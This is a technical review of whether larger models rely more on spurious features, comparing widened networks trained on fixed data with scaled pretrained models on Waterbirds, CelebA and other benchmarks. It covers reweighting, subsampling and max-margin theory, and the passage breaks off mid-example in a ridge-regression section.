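# Does model size increase reliance on spurious features? Widening networks on fixed data compared with scaling pretrained models

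## The question, the datasets and the two things being measured

A spurious correlation is a pattern that helps predict the label in a training set but plays no part in what makes the label correct. Photographs of waterbirds mostly show water, so a classifier can score well on average by using the water but fail on a mallard in a forest. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, found that widening a model on fixed, biased training data made it worse on the examples that break the correlation. Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, found that larger pretrained networks, fine-tuned on the same kind of data, often did better on such examples. The question is whether a bigger model depends more or less on spurious features. The two results may conflict,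 or they may concern different things: how much a classifier uses the spurious feature, and how well the network has encoded the feature it should use.

The *core feature* is the part of the input that determines the label, such as the bird in a bird photograph. The *spurious feature* is a part that correlates with the label in the training data but doesn't determine it, such as the background. A *group* is all the examples that share a label and a value of the spurious feature, so two kinds of bird and two kinds of background make four groups. A *minority group* is a small group in which the spurious feature points to the wrong label, such as waterbirds on land.

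Average accuracy barely drops when a model fails on a minority group, because the group is so small. Researchers therefore compute test accuracy separately for each group and report the lowest, called the *worst-group accuracy*. Several papers, including the two above, report worst-group error instead, so the accuracies quoted from them here are 100% minus the reported error.

### Four datasets

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, put together three set-ups that many later experiments reuse. For one of them, Waterbirds, they cut birds out of an existing photo collection and pasted them onto water backgrounds (ocean or lake) or land backgrounds (bamboo or broadleaf forest). Seabirds and waterfowl count as waterbirds, and all other species count as landbirds. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds are on water and 95% of landbirds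 are on land. Its 4,795 images include 3,498 landbirds on land, 1,057 waterbirds on water, 184 landbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land. A classifier that used only the background would be right on 95% of these images and wrong on every image in the two minority groups. In the test set, each type of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds, so there are enough images of the rare combinations to estimate accuracy on them.

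CelebA is a collection of celebrity portraits. The task is to tell blond hair from other hair, and the spurious feature is gender. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men. Women make up 94% of the blond people and 52% of the rest, so being male is strong evidence against "blond", but being female is only weak evidence for it. Most of the people are not blond, so a classifier that always answered "not blond" would reach 85% average accuracy on data with the training proportions, with 0% in its worst group.

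In MultiNLI the input is a pair of sentences, and the task is to decide whether the second follows from the first (entailment), contradicts it, or does neither. The spurious feature is a negation word ("nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing") in the second sentence, and 76% of the training pairs with one are contradictions. The smallest group, entailment with a negation word, has 1,521 of the 206,175 training pairs. Most contradictions contain none of the four words, so this shortcut applies to only a small part of the data.

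CivilComments consists of online comments labeled as toxic or not, and the spurious feature is whether a comment mentions a demographic identity, such as a religion or a gender. The version in *WILDS* (2020), a collection of benchmarks for models that face changed data, has eight identities and scores a model on 16 overlapping groups. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) uses a coarser version with four groups, based only on whether a comment is toxic and whether it mentions any of the eight identities. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022) lists the group sizes for the coarser version. By its counts, about 16% of the training comments that mention an identity are toxic, compared with 8% of those that do not, which is a much weaker correlation than in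 Waterbirds. Worst-group figures from the two versions are not comparable because each version divides the comments into different groups.

| Dataset | Spurious feature | Training examples | Smallest group | Its size | Its share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | background | 4,795 | waterbirds on land | 56 | 1.2% |
| CelebA | gender | 162,770 | blond men | 1,387 | 0.9% |
| MultiNLI | negation words | 206,175 | entailment with negation | 1,521 | 0.7% |
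| CivilComments (coarse) | mention of an identity | 269,038 | toxic, no identity mentioned | 12,731 | 4.7% |

CelebA has 34 times as many training images as Waterbirds, but its smallest group, blond men, makes up an even smaller share of the data. Collecting more data of the same kind would not change that share. A model could misclassify every blond man and lose less than one point of average accuracy, so average accuracy depends little on this group. Accuracy on small groups is also noisy. The CelebA validation set contains 182 blond men, and an accuracy near 50% on 182 images has a standard error of almost four points. A gap of two or three points between a small network and a large one, from a single run, is therefore weak evidence of a real difference.

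### Training on unbalanced groups

*Ordinary training*, or empirical risk minimization (ERM), minimizes the average loss over the training set, with every example weighted equally. On Waterbirds, the 56 waterbirds on land therefore get about 1% of the total weight. *Reweighting* multiplies each example's loss by 1/p, where p is its group's share of the training set. This factor is about 86 for a waterbird on land and 1.4 for a landbird on land, and it gives each of the four groups a quarter of the total weight. *Subsampling* balances the groups by keeping 56 images from each, 224 in all, and discarding the other 4,571.

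Both methods require group labels for the training data. *Class balancing* does not, since it equalizes only the classes, by discarding, resampling or reweighting examples. On CelebA, it gives blond men and women more weight, but the women still outnumber the men by 16 to 1. On MultiNLI, the three classes are already almost equally common, so class balancing changes almost nothing. Idrissi and colleagues found simple balancing of classes and of groups competitive with the best of the more elaborate methods they compared.

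A model *interpolates* when it fits every training example correctly, and it is *overparameterized* when it has more capacity than interpolation takes. At that point the training loss is close to zero in every group, whatever weight the group has. In their 2019 experiments Sagawa and colleagues fine-tuned ResNet-50, a 50-layer image network, on Waterbirds and CelebA, and the language model BERT on MultiNLI. With ordinary training, accuracy on the training set reached at least 99.9% even in the worst group. The test results were very different:

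| Dataset | Average test accuracy | Worst-group test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.3% | 60.0% |
| CelebA | 94.8% | 41.1% |
| MultiNLI | 82.5% | 65.7% |

The networks had fitted many of the minority examples using details that do not carry over to new examples, which this literature calls *memorization*. Training accuracy therefore can't show whether a network has learned to recognize the bird, because a network that has memorized 56 pictures can also score 100%.

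### Reliance and core-feature quality

In most of the classifiers in these experiments, a stack of layers turns the input into a list of numbers, called the representation, and a final linear layer turns those numbers into a label. Worst-group accuracy can be low because the representation encodes the core feature badly, or because the final layer gives a well-encoded core feature too little weight.

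A simple example is a representation with only two numbers, a core value c and a spurious value s, each either +1 or −1. The correct label is the sign of c. The final layer multiplies each number by a weight, adds the results and predicts the sign of the sum.

| c (correct label) | s | Sum with weights (0.2, 1.0) | Sum with weights (1.0, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1.2, right | +1, right |
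| +1 | −1 | −0.8, wrong | +1, right |
| −1 | +1 | +0.8, wrong | −1, right |
| −1 | −1 | −1.2, right | −1, right |

With weights (0.2, 1.0), the classifier misclassifies every example in which c and s disagree. If c and s agree in 95% of cases, as in the Waterbirds training set, average accuracy is 95% and worst-group accuracy is 0%. With weights (1.0, 0) on the same representation, it classifies every example correctly.

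Now suppose a second network encodes the core feature less well, so that c has the wrong sign for one in five examples in every group. With weights (1.0, 0), this network reaches 80% accuracy in each group, and no other weights give a higher worst-group accuracy. Its representation is worse than the first network's, but its worst-group accuracy is higher than the 0% that the first network gets with weights (0.2, 1.0). Worst-group accuracy alone therefore cannot show which network has the better representation.

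*Reliance* is how much a model's predictions depend on the spurious feature, which in the example is set by the final weights. *Core-feature quality* is how accurately a linear classifier can predict the label from the representation when the spurious correlation is absent. Izmailov and colleagues make essentially the same distinction when they attribute worst-group performance to the quality of the core-feature representation and the weight it gets in the last layer. Changing model size could affect either reliance or core-feature quality. Widening might shift weight from c to s without changing c's accuracy, and a larger pretrained network might have a more accurate c regardless of how much weight the final layer gives it.

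Real networks can come close to the toy case. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, took a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, a large general image collection, and fine-tuned it on Waterbirds with ordinary training. Worst-group accuracy was 73.8%. When they put the test birds on a plain grey background, the same network reached 93.7%, close to the 95.5% of a network trained only on birds against grey. When they trained on a version of Waterbirds with no minority examples, worst-group accuracy fell to 38.4% on ordinary test images but stayed at 94% on grey ones. The network could recognize the birds, but the backgrounds outweighed them in its predictions. As in the toy example, the network's output for a full image is close to the sum of its outputs for the bird alone and the background alone.

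Removing the background is not a clean test of core-feature quality, though, because an empty region is still an input and a network may treat it as evidence for one of the labels. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore also used *last-layer retraining*, which fits a new linear classifier to the frozen representation using held-out data with balanced groups. They applied it to synthetic images with a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half, the spurious feature, and a harder image in the bottom half, the core feature. When the two halves matched perfectly in training, the networks scored 0% in the worst group. The new classifier still identified the bottom half with high accuracy when it showed another digit or an item of clothing. It did much less well when the bottom half showed a car or a truck, unless the training data included a few mismatched images. So a network with 0% worst-group accuracy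 may or may not have encoded the core feature well.

The retrained layer is an imperfect measure. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2023) examined the method, including on medical data, and found that the retrained classifier remained susceptible to spurious correlations. A mediocre score after retraining may therefore reflect some remaining reliance on spurious features as well as a weak encoding of the core feature.

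### What "size" covers

"Model size" refers to at least four different things in these experiments. *Width* is the number of channels or units in each layer. Sagawa and colleagues trained a 10-layer network on CelebA at widths from 1 to 96. *Depth* is the number of layers. Pham and colleagues compared ResNets with 18 to 152 layers.

In simple models, the counterpart of width is the number of *random features*. For Waterbirds, Sagawa and colleagues passed each image through a fixed, pretrained 18-layer network, multiplied the output by a random matrix, set negative values to zero and fitted a logistic regression to the result. The model's size is the number of rows in the matrix, which ranged from 1 to 10,000. Adding rows gives the model more random combinations of the same network outputs, which increases its capacity to memorize but adds no new information about the bird.

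The last kind of size comes with the choice of a *pretrained backbone*, a network trained on a large general dataset before being adapted to the biased task. The alternative is to train *from scratch*, starting from random weights and using only the biased data. Backbones seldom differ in size alone. Izmailov and colleagues compared 78 models on Waterbirds that differed in architecture, pretraining method and pretraining data, which was either the standard ImageNet or a larger version with many more categories. If the largest model does best, any of these differences could be the reason. Even within one family, where only the depth changes, a deeper network may have learned better general features in pretraining.

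The width and random-feature experiments hold much more fixed, since the data, loss and training recipe stay the same while only the width or the number of random features grows. That makes them better evidence about the effect of size itself, though the models are smaller than anyone would choose in practice. The two findings at the start came from different training objectives as well as different models. Sagawa and colleagues saw the harm from widening when they reweighted the groups, whereas Pham and colleagues used ordinary training throughout.

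## Widening a model on fixed data with reweighted groups

Under reweighting, a model that misclassifies a minority group has a high training loss, however small the group is. In 2020, Sagawa and colleagues tested whether reweighting still protects minority groups as a model gets larger. They varied the model's size and kept the data and the reweighted loss fixed.

For CelebA they trained the 10-layer network, a ResNet-10, at widths from 1 to 96. They defined width as *Why neural networks find simple solutions* (2022) does for the 18-layer version. A network of width k has k filters per layer in its first block and 2k, 4k and 8k in the next three, and the standard width is 64. A network of width 1 therefore reduces a portrait to eight numbers before the final layer, and one of width 96 reduces it to 768. Most of the weights connect the filters of one layer to those of the next, so their number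 grows with the square of the width, and the widest network has thousands of times as many weights as the narrowest.

Sagawa and colleagues trained each network for 50 passes through the data at a fixed learning rate, with only a weak penalty on large weights and no random changes to the images. Worst-group accuracy was unstable from one pass to the next, so they averaged it over the last ten.

At width 1, the network's worst-group accuracy was 87.6% in training and 74.4% on the test set. As the width grew, training accuracy rose to 100% in every group, while worst-group test accuracy fell below 40%. The wide networks did worst on blond men. The drop of more than 34 points in worst-group test accuracy is much too large to be sampling noise from a small group. Average test accuracy improved over the same range, so someone who looked only at the average would have picked a wide network.

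The Waterbirds experiment used the random-feature model described earlier. The highest worst-group accuracy, 73.4%, came from a model with 90 random features, which misclassified 17.7% of its worst training group. No model that fitted every training image did better than 57.6%. Waterbirds on land were the worst group here.

### The role of reweighting

Summaries of these experiments often leave out the reweighting. When Sagawa and colleagues ran both experiments without it, worst-group accuracy was poor at every model size.

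| Dataset | Best small model, reweighted | Interpolating models, reweighted | Ordinary training, all sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 74.4% | below 40% | below 50% |
| Waterbirds | 73.4% | at most 57.6% | about 56% |

Reweighting improved small models by about 17 points on Waterbirds and at least 24 on CelebA, but widening removed that gain. On Waterbirds, the interpolating models did about as well with reweighting as without it, and on CelebA, reweighting gave the wide networks no visible advantage. The experiments therefore show that widening a model can make reweighting ineffective as a remedy for spurious correlations, but they do not show that larger models do worse without reweighting.

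Reweighting stops working because an interpolating model has a training loss close to zero in every group, however the groups are weighted. For the logistic regression on Waterbirds, if the model can separate the training classes perfectly and there is no penalty on large coefficients, training converges to exactly the same classifier whatever positive weights the examples have.

In their 2020 experiments, Sagawa and colleagues reweighted the loss by group and widened a ResNet-10, on CelebA only. *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (LaBonte, Hill and colleagues, 2024) incorrectly describes these experiments as widening ResNet-18 networks on both datasets under "class-imbalanced ERM", which is ordinary training. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (Bombari and Mondelli, 2025) correctly reports that the harm appeared with a reweighted objective and that the effect of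 size under ordinary training is less well understood. Sagawa and colleagues put the same qualification in a heading of their conference slides.

The findings broadly agree with those of Pham and colleagues where the two papers' training objectives overlap. Pham and colleagues repeated both set-ups with ordinary training and found no harm from size, so a fall in worst-group accuracy under that objective would have contradicted their result.

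Little of the evidence comes from widening a neural network, which summaries also tend to leave out. In the Waterbirds experiment, the pretrained network stayed fixed and only the logistic regression on top of it grew. Only the CelebA experiment widened a whole network. Sagawa and colleagues do not state how they initialized it, but they mention pretrained weights only for the Waterbirds features. Pretrained weights for a 10-layer network at such unusual widths would be hard to find, so the CelebA networks almost certainly started from random weights. This is consistent with LaBonte and colleagues' description of the earlier work as using linear classifiers on pretrained features or small models trained from scratch.

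### A simulation with known features

A network may score low on blond men for reasons other than relying on gender, because groups in real datasets can differ in other ways, such as how many of their labels are wrong. Sagawa and colleagues therefore built a synthetic dataset in which the groups differ only in whether the spurious feature agrees with the label.

The training set has 3,000 points. In 2,700 of them, the majority, a spurious attribute a equals the label y, and in the other 300 it is the opposite. Both y and a are either +1 or −1. Each point consists of 100 core features and 100 spurious features:

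- each core feature is y plus Gaussian noise with variance 100;
- each spurious feature is a plus Gaussian noise with variance 1.

A single core feature is nearly useless because its noise has a standard deviation of 10. The average of all 100 has a standard deviation of 1 around y, so its sign matches the label about 84% of the time. The average of the spurious features has a standard deviation of 0.1 around a, so its sign almost always matches a. A classifier that used only the core features could reach about 84% accuracy in every group, while one that used only the spurious features would score almost 100% in the majority groups and almost 0% in the minority groups.

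The model was again a reweighted logistic regression on random features. Worst-group accuracy peaked at 71.5% for a small model and levelled off at about 45% for very large ones, while average accuracy was higher for the large models. The large models fitted all 300 minority points in training, but on new data they did very well in the majority groups and badly in the minority groups. Since the groups differ only in the sign of the spurious attribute relative to the label, the large models must have relied on the spurious features. They did not rely on them entirely, because a classifier that used only those features would have a worst-group accuracy of 0%, far below 45%.

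Three changes to the data reversed the trend:

- **Balanced groups.** With as many minority points as majority points, large models had higher worst-group accuracy than any small model.
- **A less informative spurious feature.** Sagawa and colleagues measured this by the ratio of the core noise variance to the spurious noise variance, which is 100 in the main simulation. They lowered it by adding noise to the spurious features. Small models came out ahead only when the ratio was about 1 or more.
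- **No spurious signal.** When they centered the spurious features on zero, so that these contained only noise, a large model again had the best worst-group accuracy.

Extra capacity therefore lowered worst-group accuracy only when both the minority was small and the spurious feature was informative compared with the core feature. Changing how informative the spurious feature was hardly affected the small models, as one would expect if they relied mainly on the core features. Sagawa and colleagues attribute the pattern to training's tendency to find solutions that memorize few examples, and they prove a version of this for a simpler linear model.

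The simulation resembles Waterbirds more than CelebA. Its spurious attribute matches the label for 90% of the points, close to the 95% match between background and label on Waterbirds. On CelebA, the corresponding rule, that women are blond and men are not, is right for only 55% of the training images, yet worst-group accuracy fell further there. The wide networks on CelebA cannot have used gender as a simple substitute for hair color. They may have used the fact that men are rarely blond, but the simulation does not include a one-sided correlation like this.

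Sagawa and colleagues point out another simplification in their synthetic data, where models rely on the spurious feature because it is less noisy. In real images, the core feature might be just as reliable but harder to compute, and models might rely on it less for that reason. The effect of width could then depend on different properties of the data.

### Discarding data instead of reweighting it

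If a large majority is part of the problem, removing majority examples should help, even though it discards data. Sagawa and colleagues trained networks of different widths on a subsample of CelebA, using the ordinary average loss. The subsample has 1,387 images from each of the four groups, for a total of 5,548, or 3.4% of the training set.

| Model | Share of CelebA used | Average test accuracy | Worst-group test accuracy |
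|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, reweighted | 100% | 88.7% | 74.4% |
| Wide network, subsampled | 3.4% | 88.9% | 84.9% |

The wide network's worst-group accuracy was more than ten points higher, with about the same average accuracy. The effect of width also reversed on the subsampled versions of CelebA, Waterbirds and the synthetic data, where larger models had higher average and worst-group accuracy.

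This is the most informative comparison in the paper, because subsampling and reweighting both give every group the same total weight and differ mainly in how many distinct majority examples the model has to fit. The subsampled networks made 500 passes through their data, ten times as many as the reweighted ones, but this extra exposure to each image did not bring the problem back. A wide network that fits its training set can evidently classify most blond men correctly, but whether it does depends on what else is in the training set.

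Subsampling lowers average accuracy. On CelebA, the widest network with ordinary training on all the images had the best average accuracy, 95.4%, which was 6.5 points above the subsampled network. Sagawa and colleagues describe this as a tension between using all the data and using a large model. Both raise average accuracy, but in their experiments, good worst-group accuracy required giving up one of them.

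### Width and interpolation

In these experiments, widening a model also takes it from fitting part of the training set to fitting all of it. To test whether the size or the complete fit causes the harm, one can regularize a large model so that it doesn't fit every example, either by penalizing large weights more strongly or by stopping training early.

In an earlier paper, from 2019, Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on CelebA with group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO), which minimizes the highest loss of any group. With the usual weak regularization penalty, the network fitted the training set and had 41.1% accuracy on its worst test group. A penalty 1,000 times as strong raised this to 86.7%, and early stopping raised it to 88.3%. The architecture was the same in all three cases, so a large network can have high worst-group accuracy on the full dataset if it does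 not interpolate.

Idrissi and colleagues found much the same with group reweighting, which they carried out by sampling small groups more often. They tuned the penalty and the stopping time of a pretrained ResNet-50 on validation data with group labels:

| Dataset | Reweighting groups | Subsampling groups |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 84.3% | 85.6% |
| Waterbirds | 87.6% | 89.1% |

The differences are within the variation between runs. When Idrissi and colleagues allowed only a weak penalty and no early stopping, reweighting lost an average of 12 points across four datasets, compared with 1.5 for subsampling. They suggest that early stopping makes reweighting resemble subsampling, because after a few passes the network has seen all the minority examples but only some of the majority ones.

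So most of the harm seems to come from interpolation, and width matters because it makes interpolation possible, but that may not be the whole explanation. Sagawa and colleagues repeated their 2020 experiments with a strong penalty, under which even the large models no longer fitted the training set. Worst-group accuracy improved for the large reweighted models on all three datasets, but a small model was still the best on CelebA and the synthetic data. On Waterbirds, the larger models seemed to do better. When the penalty was made another 100 times stronger, large random-feature models also seemed to overtake small ones on the synthetic data. Sagawa and colleagues did not try a range of penalties on CelebA, where each would have needed its own learning rate. The one strong penalty they used there came with a learning rate 100 times smaller, so the CelebA comparison changes both the penalty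 and the learning rate.

The direction of the effect also depends on the kind of model and on how the minority differs from the majority. In *How does overparametrization affect performance on minority groups?*, Maity, Roy and colleagues (2022) analyzed random-feature regression under ordinary training, with a minority group whose inputs look like the majority's but whose outputs follow a different rule. They proved that adding features beyond the point of interpolation improves predictions for the minority. In a plain linear model with little noise, they found that overparameterization made those predictions worse. The theorem shows that larger models don't always do worse on minority groups, but it doesn't contradict the 2020 experiments, because its data contain no separate spurious feature that a model could use in place of a core feature.

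### Reliance or a worse representation?

The Waterbirds experiment shows fairly clearly that widening increased reliance on the spurious feature rather than damaging the encoding of the core feature, the bird. If anything, 10,000 random combinations of the frozen network's outputs preserve more information about the bird than 90 do. The fall from 73.4% to at most 57.6% therefore comes from the weights that the final classifier gives to the features, including those it uses to memorize individual images.

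The answer is open on CelebA because every layer changed with the width. Retraining the last layer on balanced data would have helped to separate the two explanations, but Sagawa and colleagues did not do this. The 84.9% after subsampling shows that a wide ResNet-10 can learn to recognize blond hair on men from 5,548 images. But that network learned its features from balanced data, so the result does not show what the network trained on all 162,770 images had encoded.

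The range of sizes tested also limits the conclusions we can draw from the CelebA result. The best network was the narrowest one tested, with eight numbers in its representation, and the widest was only one and a half times the standard width. All the networks had ten layers. Neither experiment compared small and large pretrained networks.

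## Why a wide model may prefer to memorize the minority

A model with enough capacity can reach zero training error on Waterbirds in at least two ways. It can recognize the birds and memorize the images where that fails, or it can classify by background and memorize the minority groups. Sagawa and colleagues think that training favors whichever solution memorizes fewer examples. When the minority is small and the core feature is noisy, that solution uses the spurious feature.

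### A linear model with room to memorize

The random features in their simulation are hard to analyze, so Sagawa and colleagues proved their result for a linear classifier with some inputs that are useful only for memorizing. The label y and the spurious attribute a are the same as in the simulation. Each example consists of:

- one core coordinate, which is y plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ_core;
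- one spurious coordinate, which is a plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ_spu;
- N noise coordinates, which are Gaussian with mean zero and variance L/N and have nothing to do with y or a.

Model size here means N. Because the variance is L/N, the squared length of an example's noise vector stays close to L as N grows.

Independent random vectors in a high-dimensional space are almost perpendicular. When N is much larger than n, the number of training examples, the classifier can therefore add a multiple α of one example's noise vector to its weights and hardly change its output on any other training or test example. Its output on the chosen example changes by about αL. Sagawa and colleagues count an example as memorized when the size of its α exceeds a fixed threshold that is inversely proportional to L.

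This linear model is a fair stand-in for the simulation. With matching noise levels, the two had similar worst-group accuracy when both were large. They differed at very small sizes, where a handful of random features captures too little of the core feature, while the linear model always has the core coordinate.

### Why reweighting drops out

The margin of an example is m = y(w·x), the classifier's output multiplied by the correct label, and it is positive when the prediction is right. The logistic loss is log(1 + e^(−m)), and reweighting multiplies it by 1/p, where p is the group's share of the data.

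Once some weight vector w separates the training classes, every margin is positive, and multiplying w by a growing factor c pushes every loss toward zero. For large c, the reweighted loss of an example is close to

(1/p) · e^(−cm) = e^(−c(m − log(1/p)/c)).

The group weight therefore has the same effect as lowering the example's margin by log(1/p)/c. For a waterbird on land, with a weight of about 86, this is 4.5/c, which approaches zero as c grows. The examples with the smallest margins also increasingly dominate the total loss. In the limit, w points in the direction that maximizes the smallest margin for a given length of w. This is called the *maximum-margin* classifier, and ordinary training and reweighting both end at it because the effect of the weights vanishes.

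An equivalent description is easier to work with. Instead of fixing the length of w and maximizing the smallest margin, one can require every margin to be at least 1 and look for the shortest w. Its squared length is roughly

w_core² + w_spu² + L · (sum of α² over the training examples).

Every memorized example adds to the sum, so a preference for short weight vectors is also a preference for memorizing little.

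### The cost of using each feature

Sagawa and colleagues compare the two extremes. One uses only the spurious feature, with w_core = 0 and w_spu = 1.3125. The theorem assumes spurious noise small enough that every spurious coordinate lies within 0.2 of +1 or −1. Majority examples then have a margin of at least 0.8 × 1.3125 = 1.05 without any memorization. For minority examples, the spurious coordinate has the wrong sign and can contribute as little as −1.2 × 1.3125 = −1.575. Memorizing each of them with a strength of αL = 2.61 raises the margin to at least 1.035. The total squared length of the weights is about 1.7 + 6.8·n_min/L, where n_min is the number of minority examples. Their Proposition 1 states the general result that the squared length needed to use the spurious feature grows only with the size of the minority.

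A classifier that uses only the core feature sets w_spu to zero. The core coordinate has the wrong sign for a share Φ(−1/σ_core) of all examples, where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. Increasing w_core makes the margins of these examples worse, so the classifier has to memorize them. By Proposition 2, every separating classifier of this kind has a squared length of at least a constant times n/L, a bound that grows with the size of the whole training set, including the majority.

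When the minority is a small enough part of the data, a classifier can separate the training examples with a smaller weight norm by relying on the spurious feature than by relying on the core feature. The maximum-margin classifier, which has the smallest norm of any separating classifier, can mix the two features, so the full proof has to cover all the combinations. It shows that this classifier memorizes at most one in 200 majority examples. A classifier that relied mainly on the noisy core feature would have to memorize far more, so the maximum-margin classifier must put a large weight on the spurious feature. That weight makes it misclassify minority examples at test time.

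Theorem 1 makes the result precise under five conditions:

- the minority is at most 1/2001 of the training data;
- the minority contains at least 100 examples;
- σ_core² is at least 1;
- σ_spu² is at most 1/(16 log(100·n_maj)), where n_maj is the number of majority examples;
- L is at most n_maj/600².

Then, for every N above some threshold, the maximum-margin classifier has a worst-group error of at least 2/3 with high probability, which is worse than random guessing.

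The theorem also covers a model with N = 0, which cannot memorize anything. With the same minority share, σ_core = 1, σ_spu = 0 and unlimited data, reweighting gives a worst-group error below 1/4. After reweighting, the minority counts as much as the majority, so the spurious attribute agrees with the label exactly half the time. It therefore contains no information about the label, and the best classifier gives it zero weight. With finite data, the estimated weights vary around their ideal values, and they vary more when the minority is rarer.

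These conditions are far from those of any dataset in the experiments. If at least 100 minority examples make up 1/2001 of the data, there must be at least 200,000 majority examples, and σ_spu can then be no more than about 0.06. On Waterbirds, the two minority groups together make up 5% of the training set. The theorem shows that the mechanism can occur but does not estimate how strong it is in a real network.

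### A simplified count

A rough count illustrates the trade-off at more ordinary proportions, though the example does not meet the theorem's conditions. It has 3,000 training points with 300 in the minority, a spurious feature without noise, and core noise with a standard deviation of 1. These values are close to those in the simulation.

A classifier that uses the spurious feature has to memorize the 300 minority points, while one that uses the core feature has to memorize the roughly 480 points whose core coordinate has the wrong sign (Φ(−1), or about 16%, of all 3,000). Subsampling keeps the 300 minority points and 300 of the majority points.

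| Training set | Points to memorize when using the spurious feature | Points to memorize when using the core feature |
|---|---|---|
| All 3,000 points | 300 | 476 |
| 600 points after subsampling | 300 | 95 |

Discarding majority points doesn't change how many points a model must memorize if it relies on the spurious feature, but it cuts that number by four fifths if the model relies on the core feature. Sagawa and colleagues give this as the reason subsampling helped their wide models when reweighting did not. Relying on the core feature would also require less memorization on the full 3,000 points if that feature were wrong for fewer than 10% of them, which requires core noise below about 0.78.

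The count treats all memorized points as equally expensive, and it allows only one feature at a time. A finer calculation removes both simplifications, if we assume that the noise vectors are exactly perpendicular. When the core and spurious coordinates give an example a margin m below 1, memorization has to supply the shortfall 1 − m. This takes α = (1 − m)/L in size and adds (1 − m)²/L to the squared length of w. The shortest separating classifier therefore minimizes

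w_core² + w_spu² + (1/L) · (sum of squared shortfalls).

Each example has the same weight in this sum, regardless of its group. So even with reweighting, a very wide model ends up with the core and spurious weights that a tiny two-feature model would get from an unweighted loss. This fits the experiments, in which ordinary training did badly at every size and widening made reweighted models do about as badly.

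For the 3,000 points, with L = 1, the minimum is at a core weight of about 0.56 and a spurious weight of about 0.68. The classifier is then right on about 99% of new majority points and 42% of new minority points. The minority figure from this idealized calculation is close to the simulation result, where worst-group accuracy levelled off at about 45%. A mixture of the two features requires less memorization than either one alone, which explains why the large models' worst-group accuracy did not fall to 0% in the simulation. After subsampling, the best spurious weight is zero, and accuracy is about 84% in every group.

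The counting argument fits CelebA less well, because gender alone predicts hair color poorly there. A one-sided version may still apply. Only about 2% of the men are blond, so a network that judged women by their hair and called every man "not blond" would have to memorize only the 1,387 blond men. If judging men by their hair would misclassify more of them than that in the training images, for instance because of poor lighting or doubtful labels, the shortcut requires less memorization. Nobody has measured this for the networks in question, and the theorem does not cover it.

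### Groups that follow different rules

The theory by Maity and colleagues gives the opposite answer because of its assumptions about the groups. An input x is a vector of d numbers with the same distribution in both groups. The output is β₀·x plus noise in the minority and β₁·x plus noise in the majority, where β₀ and β₁ are the rules that the groups follow. The model is a least-squares regression on N random features of x, with ordinary training. When N exceeds the number of examples n and many solutions fit the data perfectly, the theory uses the one with the smallest weights.

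They let N, n and d grow in fixed proportions and derived the exact limit of the squared error on the minority:

‖β₀‖²·B + ‖δ‖²·M₁ + (β₀·δ)·M₂ + τ²·V.

Here δ = β₁ − β₀ is the difference between the rules, and τ² is the variance of the output noise. B and V describe the error that would remain if both groups followed the same rule. M₁ and M₂ describe the extra error from fitting one model to two rules, and they depend on the majority's share of the data.

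Maity and colleagues prove this formula, but they rely on plots of it to conclude that overparameterization always improves the minority's predictions, or at least does not harm them. They plot the formula for various group sizes and angles between β₀ and β₁ because the effect of N is hard to see in the algebra.

The opposite answer comes from assuming that the inputs have the same distribution in both groups, which leaves no separate spurious feature for a wider model to use. In Sagawa and colleagues' model, the sign of the core feature predicts the label reasonably well in every group, and the harm comes from abandoning that rule. Here, no single rule fits both groups. The minority does badly because the model mostly learns the majority's rule, and extra features reduce the other errors in the fit.

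Maity and colleagues describe identical inputs as the worst case for the minority, since a wide model cannot use the inputs to tell the groups apart and treat them separately. That is reasonable for their own problem but misleading for spurious correlations, because the assumption removes the differences between the groups' inputs that cause the harm.

The two theories also cover different ranges of model size. Sagawa and colleagues compare a model too small to memorize with a very large one. Maity and colleagues mainly follow the error as N grows beyond n, so their claim is about models that already interpolate.

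Even within Maity and colleagues' framework, the result depends on the task. They replaced regression with maximum-margin classification in a simulation with 400 examples, 95% of them from the majority. Widening the model always helped the majority. It helped the minority when the angle between the two rules was acute but hurt it when the angle was obtuse, meaning that the rules tend to give opposite labels. Maity and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the difficulty of controlling the noise level in classification, and they leave the theory of that case open. This simulation is arguably more relevant to the image experiments than the theorem is, since those experiments are all classification tasks.

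Maity and colleagues first analyzed a plain linear regression on x itself, where the model can grow only if the inputs gain coordinates. Its smallest-weights solution captures only the part of β₀ that lies in the directions of the training inputs. With twice as many coordinates as examples, it misses half of ‖β₀‖², and with four times as many, it misses three quarters. This is why larger linear models did worse on the minority when there was little noise. Maity and colleagues found this unsatisfactory because it disagreed with the experiments of Pham and colleagues, so they turned to random features. The random-feature model has the advantage that its size can change without changing the dimension of the inputs. But since the experiments guided the choice of model, its agreement with them is weaker support than an independent prediction would be.

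### Reliance in very wide models under ordinary training

Bombari and Mondelli do include a separate spurious feature, and they measure reliance directly. An input has a core part x and a spurious part s, each with d coordinates, and the label g depends only on x. To test a trained model, they replace x with the core part x̃ of an unrelated input and leave s as it was. If the original picture is a boat on blue water, the new one might be a truck on the same blue background. Their measure of reliance is

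C = Cov(f(x̃, s), g),

the covariance between the model's output f on the altered input and the label of the original one. A model that ignores s has C = 0. If the output still leans toward "boat" when the boat is gone, C is positive.

For linear regression with more examples than coordinates and no penalty on the weights, C is zero on average, because the true weights on s are zero and least squares recovers them apart from errors due to label noise. Reliance appears with ridge regression, which adds λ times the squared length of the weights to the loss. Because the penalty applies to squares, two weights of 0.5 add half as much to the loss as a single weight of 1, so ridge regression moves some of the weight to a correlated feature.

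The smallest possible case makes this visible. Suppose x and s are single numbers with variance 1 and correlation 0.9, the label equals x, and there is unlimited data. Ridge regression then gives:

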